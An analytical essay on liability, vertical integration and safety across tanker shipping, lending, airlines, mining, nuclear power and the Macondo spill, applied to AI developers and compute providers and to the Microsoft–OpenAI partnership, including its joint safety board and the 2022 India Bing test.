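Oil companies had reason to think that *q* was well above zero. The federal Act did not make the owner of the cargo liable, but Florida and some other states did. Courts could also hold a company liable if it controlled its contractor. In one earlier case, a court accepted initial evidence that Standard Oil controlled its contractors' training, largely because the company had given them safety manuals. A spill could also damage an oil company's reputation, even if another firm owned the ship.

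Brooks used records from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which show who operated each vessel. He followed about 20 of the largest oil companies, including their shipping subsidiaries.

| Year | Crude oil shipped by water within the US (million short tons) | Carried by the large oil companies (million short tons) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 178.4 | 48.7 | 27.3% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% |
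| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% |
| 1993 | 147.5 | 99.4 | 67.4% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% |

The share had stayed between 27% and 29% for eight years before more than doubling. The companies' share of gasoline and other refined products also rose, but less sharply. ARCO decided to ship all its oil itself, citing control over the tankers. A senior representative of Chevron's shipping business told Brooks that the best way to limit the risk was for the company to manage transport itself.

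Brooks found evidence against three other explanations. Pipelines carried about the same amount of oil throughout, so oil had not moved to them. There was also no general trend among oil companies. In the United Kingdom, where liability rules did not change, the large companies' domestic tanker shipments rose 12% in 1990 and fell back by 1991, while their American tanker shipments rose 114%. Independent carriers had not become too expensive either, since even if they had passed on the whole insurance surcharge for American waters, it would have added only about 1.4% to 2.2% to refiners' costs.

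The evidence that independents stayed in business is weaker. A government-commissioned study found that 25 of the best-known independents had hardly changed their American trade, but domestic cargoes depend on the American-registered fleet, where Brooks's figures imply that the capacity of owners other than the large oil companies fell by nearly half between 1990 and 1996. Most of that fall came after 1991, so it can't explain the jump in 1990, but it may help explain why the share stayed high.

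The Act alone is also unlikely to explain the shift, because it became law only in August 1990. Even if the large companies had carried every barrel from the start of that month, and their usual 28.8% before it, their share for the year would have been under 60%. So the shift must have begun earlier, perhaps because of the spill itself, the new state laws or the expectation of a federal one. Companies may also have changed how they filled in the records. Brooks repeated the comparison with the 20 largest operators of 1990, whose share rose from 38% to 76%, but those figures come from the same records.

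About 65% of the oil in these figures came from Alaska, so the result may depend heavily on the decisions of a few companies. Brooks also could not separate the effect of larger damages from that of a greater chance of paying for someone else's spill, because both increased at the same time.

Tankers and barges spilled 12 million gallons in 1989, mostly from the *Exxon Valdez*, and 1.4 million in 1996, while the number of spills fell from 704 to 435. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from ownership. The number of spills had been falling since 1980, when it was 1,346, and the companies were moving less oil by water. They also inspected hired ships more strictly, and the Act required double hulls on all tankers by 2010.

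Many oil companies took control of shipping but tried to limit their liability for it, and many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's. Exxon renamed its existing shipping subsidiary Sea-River but denied doing so to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. A subsidiary can be as judgment-proof as an independent firm unless a court makes the parent pay. After the *Valdez* spill, a court held Exxon criminally responsible for its shipping subsidiary because Exxon controlled it. Likewise, in the earlier example, Northgate's purchase of Larch would give an injured patient access to Northgate's money only if the law let the patient's claim reach Northgate.

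### When a financier has to pay

Oil companies could respond to liability by running the ships themselves. A lender usually can't run its borrower's business, so holding lenders liable may have different effects. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders pay for accidents can make accidents more frequent. Boyer and Laffont (1997), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, found that if a bank can't observe its borrower's precautions, it can be better to make the bank pay for only part of the damage.

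Suppose Larch has no money and Northgate supplies it with $60 million of compute on credit. Larch's model earns $100 million if there is no accident. If there is an accident, the model earns nothing and does $120 million of harm to outsiders. Precautions cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. Northgate competes with other providers, so it charges just enough to break even on average.

The first case is a precaution that Northgate can check, such as an outside test costing $12 million. If Northgate isn't liable, the two companies together expect to gain $20 million without the test and $18 million with it, so they skip it. If Northgate must pay for the $120 million of harm, they expect to lose $4 million without the test and gain $6 million with it. Liability therefore leads Northgate to make the test a condition of the credit.

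A precaution that Northgate can't check works differently. Suppose it consists of careful work by Larch's staff, which costs Larch the equivalent of $3 million. When Northgate isn't liable, it asks Larch to repay $66.7 million if all goes well. Larch then keeps $33.3 million, so raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points is worth $3.3 million to Larch, which is more than the careful work costs, and Larch takes care.

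If Northgate is liable for $50 million of the harm, it must ask for a repayment of at least $72.2 million to cover that risk, which leaves Larch with $27.8 million. Care is then worth only $2.8 million to Larch, so Larch stops taking care. Northgate foresees this and raises the repayment to $87.5 million. The deal still goes ahead, with twice the chance of an accident. If Northgate were liable for the full $120 million, no repayment that Larch could afford would cover the risk, and the project would stop, even though with proper care it would have been worth $15 million after counting the harm.

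Northgate's ability to see the precautions therefore matters at least as much as its wealth. The case for extended liability is stronger if the financier can inspect the work and attach conditions to its support than if it can only charge more.

### Liability further up the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its economic model, one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider and the businesses can both spend money to make the AI model safer, and they bargain over the fee for using it. At first only the businesses pay for accidents, but the provider still has some reason to invest in safety because its customers will pay more for a safer AI model.

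Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. The incentive to spend on safety rises or falls with a product of two terms:

- without provider liability, (1 − *a* − *w*) × *b*
- with provider liability, (1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ)

The 1 is the highest price any consumer would pay, *a* is the businesses' cost of production with a perfectly trained AI model, and *w* is the cost of running the model. *b* represents the accident costs that more safety training could reduce. The new liability adds *b*ₚ, which training can reduce, and *a*ₚ, which it can't.

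Suppose the first bracket is 0.50 and *b* is 0.020, so the product is 0.0100. A new liability that training can mostly avoid, with *b*ₚ = 0.010 and *a*ₚ = 0.001, raises the product to about 0.0150, and safety spending goes up. A liability that training can hardly affect, with *b*ₚ = 0.001 and *a*ₚ = 0.050, lowers the product to about 0.0095. Safety spending then goes down because the companies sell less and earn less, which makes a safer AI model worth less to them. Liability is therefore most useful for harms that a company knows how to prevent.

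If a regulator merely moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, only the fee changes. The provider raises it to cover its new costs, the businesses' other costs fall by the same amount, and everyone invests as before. This result depends on Tsoy's assumption that the companies bargain over safety spending as well as the fee. It also assumes that everyone can pay damages. If the businesses couldn't, moving liability to a richer provider would make someone pay for harm that nobody was paying for. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, for which the ability to pay matters most.

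Much of the reasoning about fees still holds for a compute provider, which is one stage further up the supply chain. If a law made Northgate liable for its customers' models, Northgate would charge more for compute, and Larch would pass some of that on. Long contracts could delay this. If Northgate had already fixed its price for five years, it would bear the new cost until the contract ended, unless the contract let it renegotiate.

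The effect on safety spending applies less well to compute providers, because Tsoy's provider trains the AI model and can make it safer directly. A compute provider can secure its data centres, watch for misuse and demand evidence of testing, but it can't retrain a customer's model. Its liability reduces risk only if it uses its position to make the developer more careful. If giving a contractor safety manuals helps to prove control, as the Standard Oil case suggests, a compute provider may see legal danger in attaching detailed safety conditions to its contracts, and may prefer to know as little as possible.

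The comparison with tankers has limits too. An oil company could hire experienced crews and run ships by methods the whole industry understood. A cloud company that bought an AI developer would acquire its researchers, but they may not know how to prevent the harm. Oil spills are also easy to see and to trace to a ship, so the cargo's owner can't easily avoid blame. Some AI harms are similar, such as a cyberattack that investigators trace to one model. Others, such as many small errors in medical advice, may take years to notice and be difficult to attribute. They resemble the workplace diseases that Ringleb and Wiggins studied, where moving the risk to a smaller company was more attractive.

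### Whether AI developers are judgment-proof

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus of damages too large to insure. By Shavell's definition, even a very large developer could therefore be judgment-proof for some harms. With quarterly revenue of $11.6 billion, Anthropic could probably have paid the settlements and restoration costs of the *Exxon Valdez*, but it could not pay for a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

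Revenue also overstates what a developer could pay. Anthropic has promised much of its future income to its compute suppliers, who would compete with victims for its remaining money if the company failed. A developer's value rests largely on the profits that investors expect from its models, and a disaster serious enough to bring enormous claims would probably also destroy much of that value. Smaller developers would reach the limit of what they could pay much sooner.

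A large developer can pay for ordinary harms, such as a wrong dose that injures one patient, so liability can work normally. The judgment-proof problem grows with the size of the harm. A developer has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than it could pay. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft could pay, extending liability to them could give them a reason to prevent it. Whether this would also make the developer more careful depends on Shavell's other condition, control. A minority shareholder without votes has little control, but a compute provider that can inspect tests and refuse capacity may have a good deal.

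Compulsory insurance is less promising for the largest harms if insurers won't cover them, since requiring a policy that nobody sells amounts to a ban. Some disasters would cost more than even the cloud companies could pay. Safety rules that apply before an accident don't depend on how much a company can pay afterwards, but as Shavell points out, how well they work depends on how well the regulator knows what to require.

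## Safety when airlines, mines and drilling rigs use contractors

A contractor that could easily pay for its mistakes may still do worse work than a company's own staff. The contractor's managers may not hear about a problem in time, or may gain nothing from a precaution that mainly protects the customer. But a contractor may do better work if the job is its speciality. Economists have tested these possibilities by counting late flights, dirty kitchens or injured miners, and the results vary by industry.

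### Airlines in bad weather

Large American airlines such as Delta and United sell tickets for many short flights that smaller regional airlines operate under the large airline's name. Some regionals are subsidiaries of the large airlines, and others are independent companies, which are cheaper mainly because they can avoid paying the wages that unions have negotiated with the large airlines. The large airline sets the schedule, keeps the ticket money and pays the regional a flat fee for each flight, with some incentives for punctuality.

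Bad weather calls for decisions that the contract can't cover. When a storm slows landings at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cuts the number of flights allowed to land there. The large airline then wants to cancel or delay one of its less valuable flights so that a more valuable one can use the landing slot. If the airline or its subsidiary operates the less valuable flight, it can order the swap. An independent regional airline has to agree, under severe time pressure, to a change that costs it money and benefits only the large airline.

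Forbes and Lederman (2009), in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, examined whether airlines own their regional carriers where decisions about slots are most frequent or matter most. Comparing routes between pairs of cities, they found that airlines were more likely to use a regional they owned on routes with bad weather and on routes more closely tied to the rest of their network. This fits Williamson's argument that uncertainty favours ownership. But it shows only where airlines thought ownership was worth its cost, and stormy routes may differ from others in ways unrelated to slots.

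In a 2010 study of the results, the same two economists compared large airlines at the same airport on the same day. Those that owned their regionals had shorter delays and fewer cancellations, and the advantage grew in bad weather. It is hard to rule out that airlines that own their regionals are also better run in other respects.

Neither study could separate the power to order a swap from the power to manage the crew. Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025), in *What Does Governance Do?*, separated them using records of about 628,000 flights from early 2017. They compared flights that the same airline sold on the same route, so its control over landing slots was the same. On ordinary days, flights with the airline's own crews had about seven minutes less delay than flights run by independent regionals. The gap widened by three minutes on days when the FAA restricted landings. Subsidiaries also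 did better than independents, but by much less, perhaps because the large airline doesn't manage a subsidiary's staff directly.

The independent regionals with the most valuable long-term relationships did as well as the airline's own crews, and their flights were about seven minutes less late than those of other independents. Forbes and colleagues explain this with a model in which the airline can't watch an independent's crew and can pay only for punctuality. Suppose the best level of effort is worth 100 to the airline and costs the regional 50, for a joint gain of 50. Under the formal contract, the regional makes only half that effort and the joint gain is 37.5. An informal promise can secure the full effort if the partners expect at least four more periods together, because the extra 12.5 from each must make up for the 50 at stake in the present one.

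Forbes and colleagues couldn't observe the value of a relationship, so they inferred it from the weather on a regional airline's routes, reasoning that major airlines give the stormiest routes to the partners with the most to lose. The major airlines also fly different aircraft models from the regionals, which may explain part of the seven-minute difference.

A bigger limitation here is that flight delays don't measure safety. These studies show that ownership can make a company quicker to adapt and its staff more diligent, but not that an owner will use this advantage for safety.

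### Restaurants that share a name

A franchised restaurant belongs to a local owner who pays to use a chain's name. Customers usually can't tell it from one the chain owns, so if they find one branch dirty, they may avoid the whole chain. The local owner loses only that branch's customers, and so has less reason to pay for cleaning than the chain would.

Jin and Leslie (2009) tested this in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, using health inspectors' scores for restaurants in Los Angeles County. Chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, and franchised branches tended to be less clean than branches the chain owned. Reputation also had more effect on hygiene in areas where customers were more likely to return. These comparisons are between different restaurants, and chains choose which branches to franchise, so location or management may explain some of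 the difference. The scores also reflect what inspectors saw, not how many customers fell ill.

In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to post their inspection grades for customers to see. Hygiene improved significantly, even though restaurants already had a reason to stay clean to protect their reputations. Posted grades let customers judge each branch separately from its brand, so branches gain less from free-riding on the brand's reputation, without any change in ownership.

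### Contract miners

Some coal companies hire contractors to run their mines. The contractor usually digs the coal for an agreed price, often with equipment it leases from the company that controls the mine. It may therefore have few assets that a court could seize, and every hour it spends on precautions reduces its profit.

Buessing and Weil (2013), in *Impact of contracting on occupational injuries and fatalities in underground coal mining*, expected contracting to hurt more miners. They analysed US government records of injuries and deaths in underground coal mines from 2000 to 2012, allowing for mining method, geology, union membership, past safety violations, and the size of the mine and of the company controlling it. Their preliminary results suggested that contract miners faced more risk than direct employees, particularly in some of the mines whose controlling company did not own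 both mines and processing plants. The safety of contractors' workers also depended on the controlling company's own record of violations, so a mine owner still seems to influence how dangerous the work is after contracting it out.

The finding about integrated companies is the closest any of these studies comes to the question of vertical integration and safety. It is possibly explained by the fact that a company with a processing plant loses more when an accident interrupts the supply of coal. But Buessing and Weil presented their work at a conference as preliminary and did not report the size of the effect.

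The records also have a serious gap, because American mines report injuries one by one but the official data don't assign contractors' working hours to individual mines. Pappas and Mark (2011), two engineers at the federal occupational safety institute, warned in *A deeper look at contractor injuries in underground coal mines* that published injury rates may mislead for this reason. Suppose a contractor's staff work a total of 200,000 hours at two mines and suffer eight injuries at the first and two at the second. If they split their time equally, the first mine's injury rate is four times the second's. If they spent 160,000 hours at the first and 40,000 at the second, both mines have a rate of five injuries per 100,000 hours.

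The same gap makes national trends hard to read. Contract miners' share of injuries rose from 3.3% in 1983 to 12.5% in 2015, according to research by the health researcher Lee Friedman and his colleagues, reported in Energy News Network's *Contract coal miners face longer hours, higher risk than full-time peers* (2021). That could happen without contract work becoming more dangerous, if contractors' share of the hours worked grew as fast. Pappas and Mark noted that the number of contractors in underground coal mines had nearly doubled in about a decade. Lower wages give mining companies a reason to hire contractors. Bob Sandidge, who runs a mining contractor, told Energy News Network that his workers typically earned $1 to $6 an hour less than direct employees.

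### Nuclear plants after a sale

Evidence from the American nuclear industry points the other way. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and local utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at the reactors that utilities kept, using measures including fires, unplanned events that could have led to an accident, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also generated more electricity.

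A regulated utility earned a return on its investment in a plant, and its profit depended less on how well the plant ran. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, argues that this can lead to neglect, and cites a 2012 study by Davis and Wolfram that found large increases in capacity use at reactors sold to independent owners. An independent owner earns money only when it sells electricity. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown loses its owner $960,000 in sales. In a 2014 article for a London School of Economics website, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman explains that plant managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding safety incidents.

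The sales changed both who owned the plants and how the plants earned money, so Hausman's comparison can't show which change improved safety. Specialisation may also have helped, since buyers such as Exelon and Entergy ran many reactors and could apply lessons from one plant at another. Hausman's measures record relatively small problems, and no American reactor melted down in those years, so her data provide little evidence on whether the sales changed the chance of a disaster.

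The result still counts against any general claim that separating the stages of an industry harms safety. The result is less relevant to whether a company should hand dangerous work to a contractor, because the new owners ran the reactors themselves. They held the test results, could shut the plant down and bore the cost when it stopped. The sales separated the reactors from the local business of delivering electricity to homes. Each plant also kept the same federal regulator, which stations inspectors on site.

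### The Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven workers died, none of them BP employees, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP led the project and made the main decisions about the well's design. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement that had to keep oil and gas out of the well.

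President Obama appointed a National Commission, which reported in January 2011. It traced most of the mistakes to poor management at all three companies. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk, most of which saved time. BP's staff on shore made six of them alone, including the decision to send home a team that could have checked the cement. Halliburton, perhaps with BP, was responsible for going ahead without reliable test results for the cement. The remaining two were made on the rig and involved both BP and Transocean. The commission did not assign percentages of fault, but in 2014 a federal judge put 67% on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton.

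Several warnings never reached the people who needed them:

- In February 2010, Halliburton's laboratory tests suggested that the cement mixture would be unstable. Halliburton sent BP the figures from one test in March, among other technical data, but apparently didn't point out the problem, and BP apparently didn't ask about it. Halliburton later said that these tests were preliminary.
- Many people at BP and Halliburton knew that the cement job was difficult. Most of Transocean's crew did not, although they had to test the seal and watch the well afterwards. During the test, pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the cement had failed. The crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on.
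- Four months earlier, gas had broken into another Transocean rig in the North Sea in very similar circumstances. Transocean sent a warning to its North Sea crews, but the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* never received it.

The Commission called the information at Macondo "excessively compartmentalized". Common ownership would probably have made the first two failures less likely, but the third happened inside a single company. The Commission also found that BP sometimes failed to share important information among its own staff.

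Transocean charged BP by the day, so another day of testing would have cost Transocean little, while the rig and its services cost BP about $1 million a day. BP, the company that lost money from delay, also had most of the authority. Transocean's crew could have insisted on a new test, and their employer had little financial reason to object. They may have deferred to BP or believed the explanation.

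BP had also promised to cover Transocean's liability for oil that escaped underwater. In 2012 a judge upheld that promise for compensation to victims, but not for punitive damages or civil fines under federal law. A contractor with such a promise faces less financial risk from a spill, though its own workers on the rig are still in danger.

### What carries over to AI

The airline studies concern quick adaptation. An AI developer that finds a dangerous fault after release may need its compute provider to act within hours, much as an airline needs a regional carrier to give up a landing slot. But a takedown is easier to write into a contract than a slot swap, because neither company has to predict what might go wrong. Northgate could promise to remove any model within an hour of Larch's request. Ownership should help more with measures that call for judgement, such as restricting some customers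 while engineers test a fix. It would also let Northgate take chips away from safety tests to serve customers in a busy week.

Close independent partners were as safe as the airlines' own crews, which suggests that AI developers and compute providers might also maintain safety without one buying the other. However, a developer that spreads its models over several clouds has less to lose with each provider. Buying a developer might also improve safety less than the buyer hopes if the developer remains a separately managed subsidiary, since airlines got only a small part of the improvement from subsidiaries.

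Free-riding on a shared brand probably matters less between large AI companies than between restaurants. Anthropic's models carry their own name in Amazon's catalogue, so Anthropic suffers if they misbehave. A small developer is more likely to free-ride if customers choose its model because they trust the cloud company that sells it. Large developers may also free-ride on the reputation of AI as a whole, because an accident at one of them could bring restrictions on all. Buying a data centre would not change that, but it might help if outsiders published comparable test results, like the restaurant grades. This would work only if the tests caught the faults that matter, and models are much harder to inspect than kitchens.

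Specialised skill is a reason to leave developers independent, because the people who know most about a model's faults work for the company that trained it. A cloud company's managers know far more about running and protecting data centres than about those faults. The nuclear result applies less easily to AI because it depended on how reactors earn money. A serious fault usually shuts a reactor down and stops its income, but Larch's model would keep earning money while it overstated doses, at least until somebody noticed.

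Of the four mechanisms, the loss of information between companies has the closest parallel in AI. Halliburton had test results that BP failed to question, much as Larch knew about the fault and Northgate knew the customers. FTC staff described no duty in the AI partnerships to pass on safety results. A duty to share would not have been enough at Macondo, where BP received figures from one of the cement tests. A useful clause would also have to make the sender flag worrying results and name someone at the other company who must respond. Companies that own both the data centre and the model need a similar rule between departments.

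The biggest difference is that accidents in these industries are frequent enough to count. The CDC's *Coal Contractor Mining Facts* lists 481 injuries that kept coal contractors' employees off work in 2008. Even there, the worst outcomes are too rare for reliable comparisons. Only 20 contractor employees died underground in the ten years to 2008, and the CDC didn't calculate an underground death rate for 2008 because there were only three deaths.

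Serious AI accidents would be rarer still. If common ownership halved a company's yearly chance of causing one, from 2% to 1%, ten companies under common ownership would average one accident over ten years, and ten separate companies would average two. There would be about a 40% chance that the first group had at least as many accidents as the second, so the accident record would be weak evidence of the benefit, even though the benefit was large.

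Minor AI failures are common enough to count, but researchers would also need to know how much people used each model and for what. A developer holds those records for its own service, and a cloud company may hold them for the models in its catalogue, so researchers face the same problem as with the contract miners' missing hours. New models also replace old ones within months, which leaves little time for a before-and-after comparison like Hausman's.

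The rate of minor accidents may also be a poor guide to the risk of a major one. Before the blowout, the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

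## Microsoft and OpenAI

A lawsuit has revealed an unusual amount about how the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI works, although nobody has traced a disaster to the partnership. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit and that Microsoft had helped them. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, made thousands of pages of emails, contract terms and testimony public before it went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

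The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims on May 18, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So no court ruled on whether OpenAI had neglected safety or Microsoft had encouraged it. The witnesses testified under oath, but many had taken sides in the events they described, and much of the public detail about the contracts comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers.

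### What Microsoft's investments bought

OpenAI sought a partner because it needed compute. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified that the founders realised in 2017 that they would "need a big computer" and began discussing ways to pay for it, including a for-profit company. The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, then settled on half of that in the hope that a smaller sum would push OpenAI to sell products. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes their account of this and two later investments:

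| Year | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | What Microsoft could sell | Microsoft staff allowed at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | One model | None mentioned |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Any model developed during the agreement | 10 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year | Anything developed before or during the agreement | 20 |

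All three agreements left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has described as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the broad outline in court. He testified that Microsoft had also gained the right to take part in "major decisions" affecting its sales of OpenAI's technology, and that it would eventually be able to place one employee at OpenAI for every ten that OpenAI had, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Withholding a model from sale would presumably count as a major decision, though it is unclear from the testimony whether Microsoft could block that decision or only argue against it.

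Microsoft could also use its money to encourage releases. Musk's lawyers say Microsoft told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the $10 billion investment. They say OpenAI expanded its sales team to reach that target. Nadella said Microsoft had taken a large risk for its shareholders and negotiated the best deal it could.

The 2019 deal also restricted how OpenAI could keep a promise in its charter. The charter said that if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, made keeping this promise his main safety demand in the negotiations. Tech Brew reports that he discovered, as the deal was closing, that Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes reporting that Altman denied the provision existed.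 Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman directly that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The veto would not have prevented OpenAI from ceasing to compete, but it could have prevented a merger with the safer rival.

In 2023 Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies dropped that general exclusivity in January 2025, but Microsoft's Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

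### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI started a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Models that crossed agreed capability thresholds went to the board for review before their first release or before either company built them into a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, sometimes with the help of outside testers. The board reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each finished product itself and could add safeguards such as content filters.

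The paper's description of the board leaves out who its members were, how they reached decisions, and what happened if the companies disagreed. No public list of members has emerged. It is also unclear whether either company had promised in a contract to follow the board's decisions.

People at OpenAI nevertheless treated the joint board's approval as necessary for a release. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. If that is right, the joint board sometimes refused approval, or at least delayed it. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely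 seemed to slow anything down.

Toner doubted that the tests were very reliable. In a deposition, she compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

### The test in India

Kokotajlo made the first public allegation about India in June 2024, when he told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing there in 2022 (Roose, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version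 more widely.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said "more research" had shown that Bing ran a "small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. The NZ Herald's reprint of the article still contains only the denial.

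Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 to 2024, testified at the 2026 trial that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low so that people would reliably follow the process once models became more dangerous. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, made the same point about process.

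Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director at the time, confirmed in a deposition that Altman had failed to tell the directors about the test. According to the reporting that thezvi quotes, she learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India.

The main facts are no longer in dispute. Microsoft gave some users in India an early version of GPT-4 without the joint review, and the board approved the trial afterwards. The public accounts don't establish how many people used it, who at Microsoft decided to go ahead, or whether that person knew the rule. Shaw also said that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the first public release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, but Microsoft's paper dates the joint board's procedures to 2021. The board may have changed its name or form in between.

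Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so it could skip the review and start the test without any action by OpenAI. OpenAI had little control over the full launch either. It reportedly warned Microsoft to go slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing because of the risk of inaccurate and unpredictable answers (Warren, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*). Microsoft launched anyway, and Bing gave the kind of answers OpenAI had worried about.

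A merger would have put the Bing team and the safety reviewers under one chief executive, who could have disciplined whoever skipped the review. But a product team in a hurry can ignore its own company's review too, so the temptation to skip it would have remained. A technical barrier would have been more reliable. For example, OpenAI could have delivered new models in a form that Microsoft could run only after the board had approved them.

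Accountability was also weak in this episode. The test took well over a year to become public, and did so only because a former employee had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, putting about $1.7 million of his shares at risk. Microsoft's first answer was wrong, which suggests either that its press office asked the wrong people or that the company had no easily checked record of which model had answered which users. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the test in a letter to Altman. There is no sign that either company faced any penalty.

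### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the head of the for-profit company, and in November 2023 it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, who sat on the board, had prepared a report accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six issues had contributed to the decision. Three of them concerned the joint safety board: the India test, the claim that the safety board had approved all three additions to GPT-4, and a claim that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. The directors were trying to oversee both Altman and the safety process, but they learned about that process mainly from him.

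Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. Over the following weekend it offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and then to all of OpenAI's employees. Hundreds of them said they would go. Microsoft also had not yet handed over billions of dollars it had promised to invest.

The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Sutskever voted for his return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise "be destroyed". Mira Murati, briefly the interim chief executive, testified that the company had been at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

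The job offer was expensive but feasible. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. That was roughly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI over four years, but most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff's knowledge and in technology that Microsoft had already licensed.

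Besides the salaries an ordinary rival could have offered, Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff the chips they were used to and the right to keep working with OpenAI's existing models. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. She testified for Musk's side and has close personal ties to him, but the remark fits Nadella's public statement that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

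In Hart and Moore's terms, the nonprofit board controlled the company but could not exclude Microsoft from most of what made the company valuable. It could forbid employees to work on a model at OpenAI, but it could not stop them from resigning to work on similar models at Microsoft or take back what Microsoft had licensed.

Microsoft was probably not the only cause of the reversal. The directors gave very little explanation for dismissing Altman, and Murati, who had her own complaints about him, said they had not followed a process that people could trust. The dismissal also endangered a planned deal in which employees would sell some of their shares, and many employees were loyal to Altman. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff, even with Microsoft's job offer.

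The board was also not trying to withhold a particular model, so the episode is only indirect evidence about what would happen if it did. If the directors had kept Altman but decided that a newly trained model was too dangerous to release, staff who agreed might have stayed. Those who disagreed could have moved to Microsoft, which might already have had the model, unless it counted as AGI. The board's decision would have lasted only if Microsoft or most of the staff had accepted it.

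If Microsoft had owned OpenAI outright in 2023, there would have been no independent board to dismiss Altman. The partnership gave OpenAI's directors more freedom than a subsidiary's directors would have had, but they lost it within five days of dismissing him.

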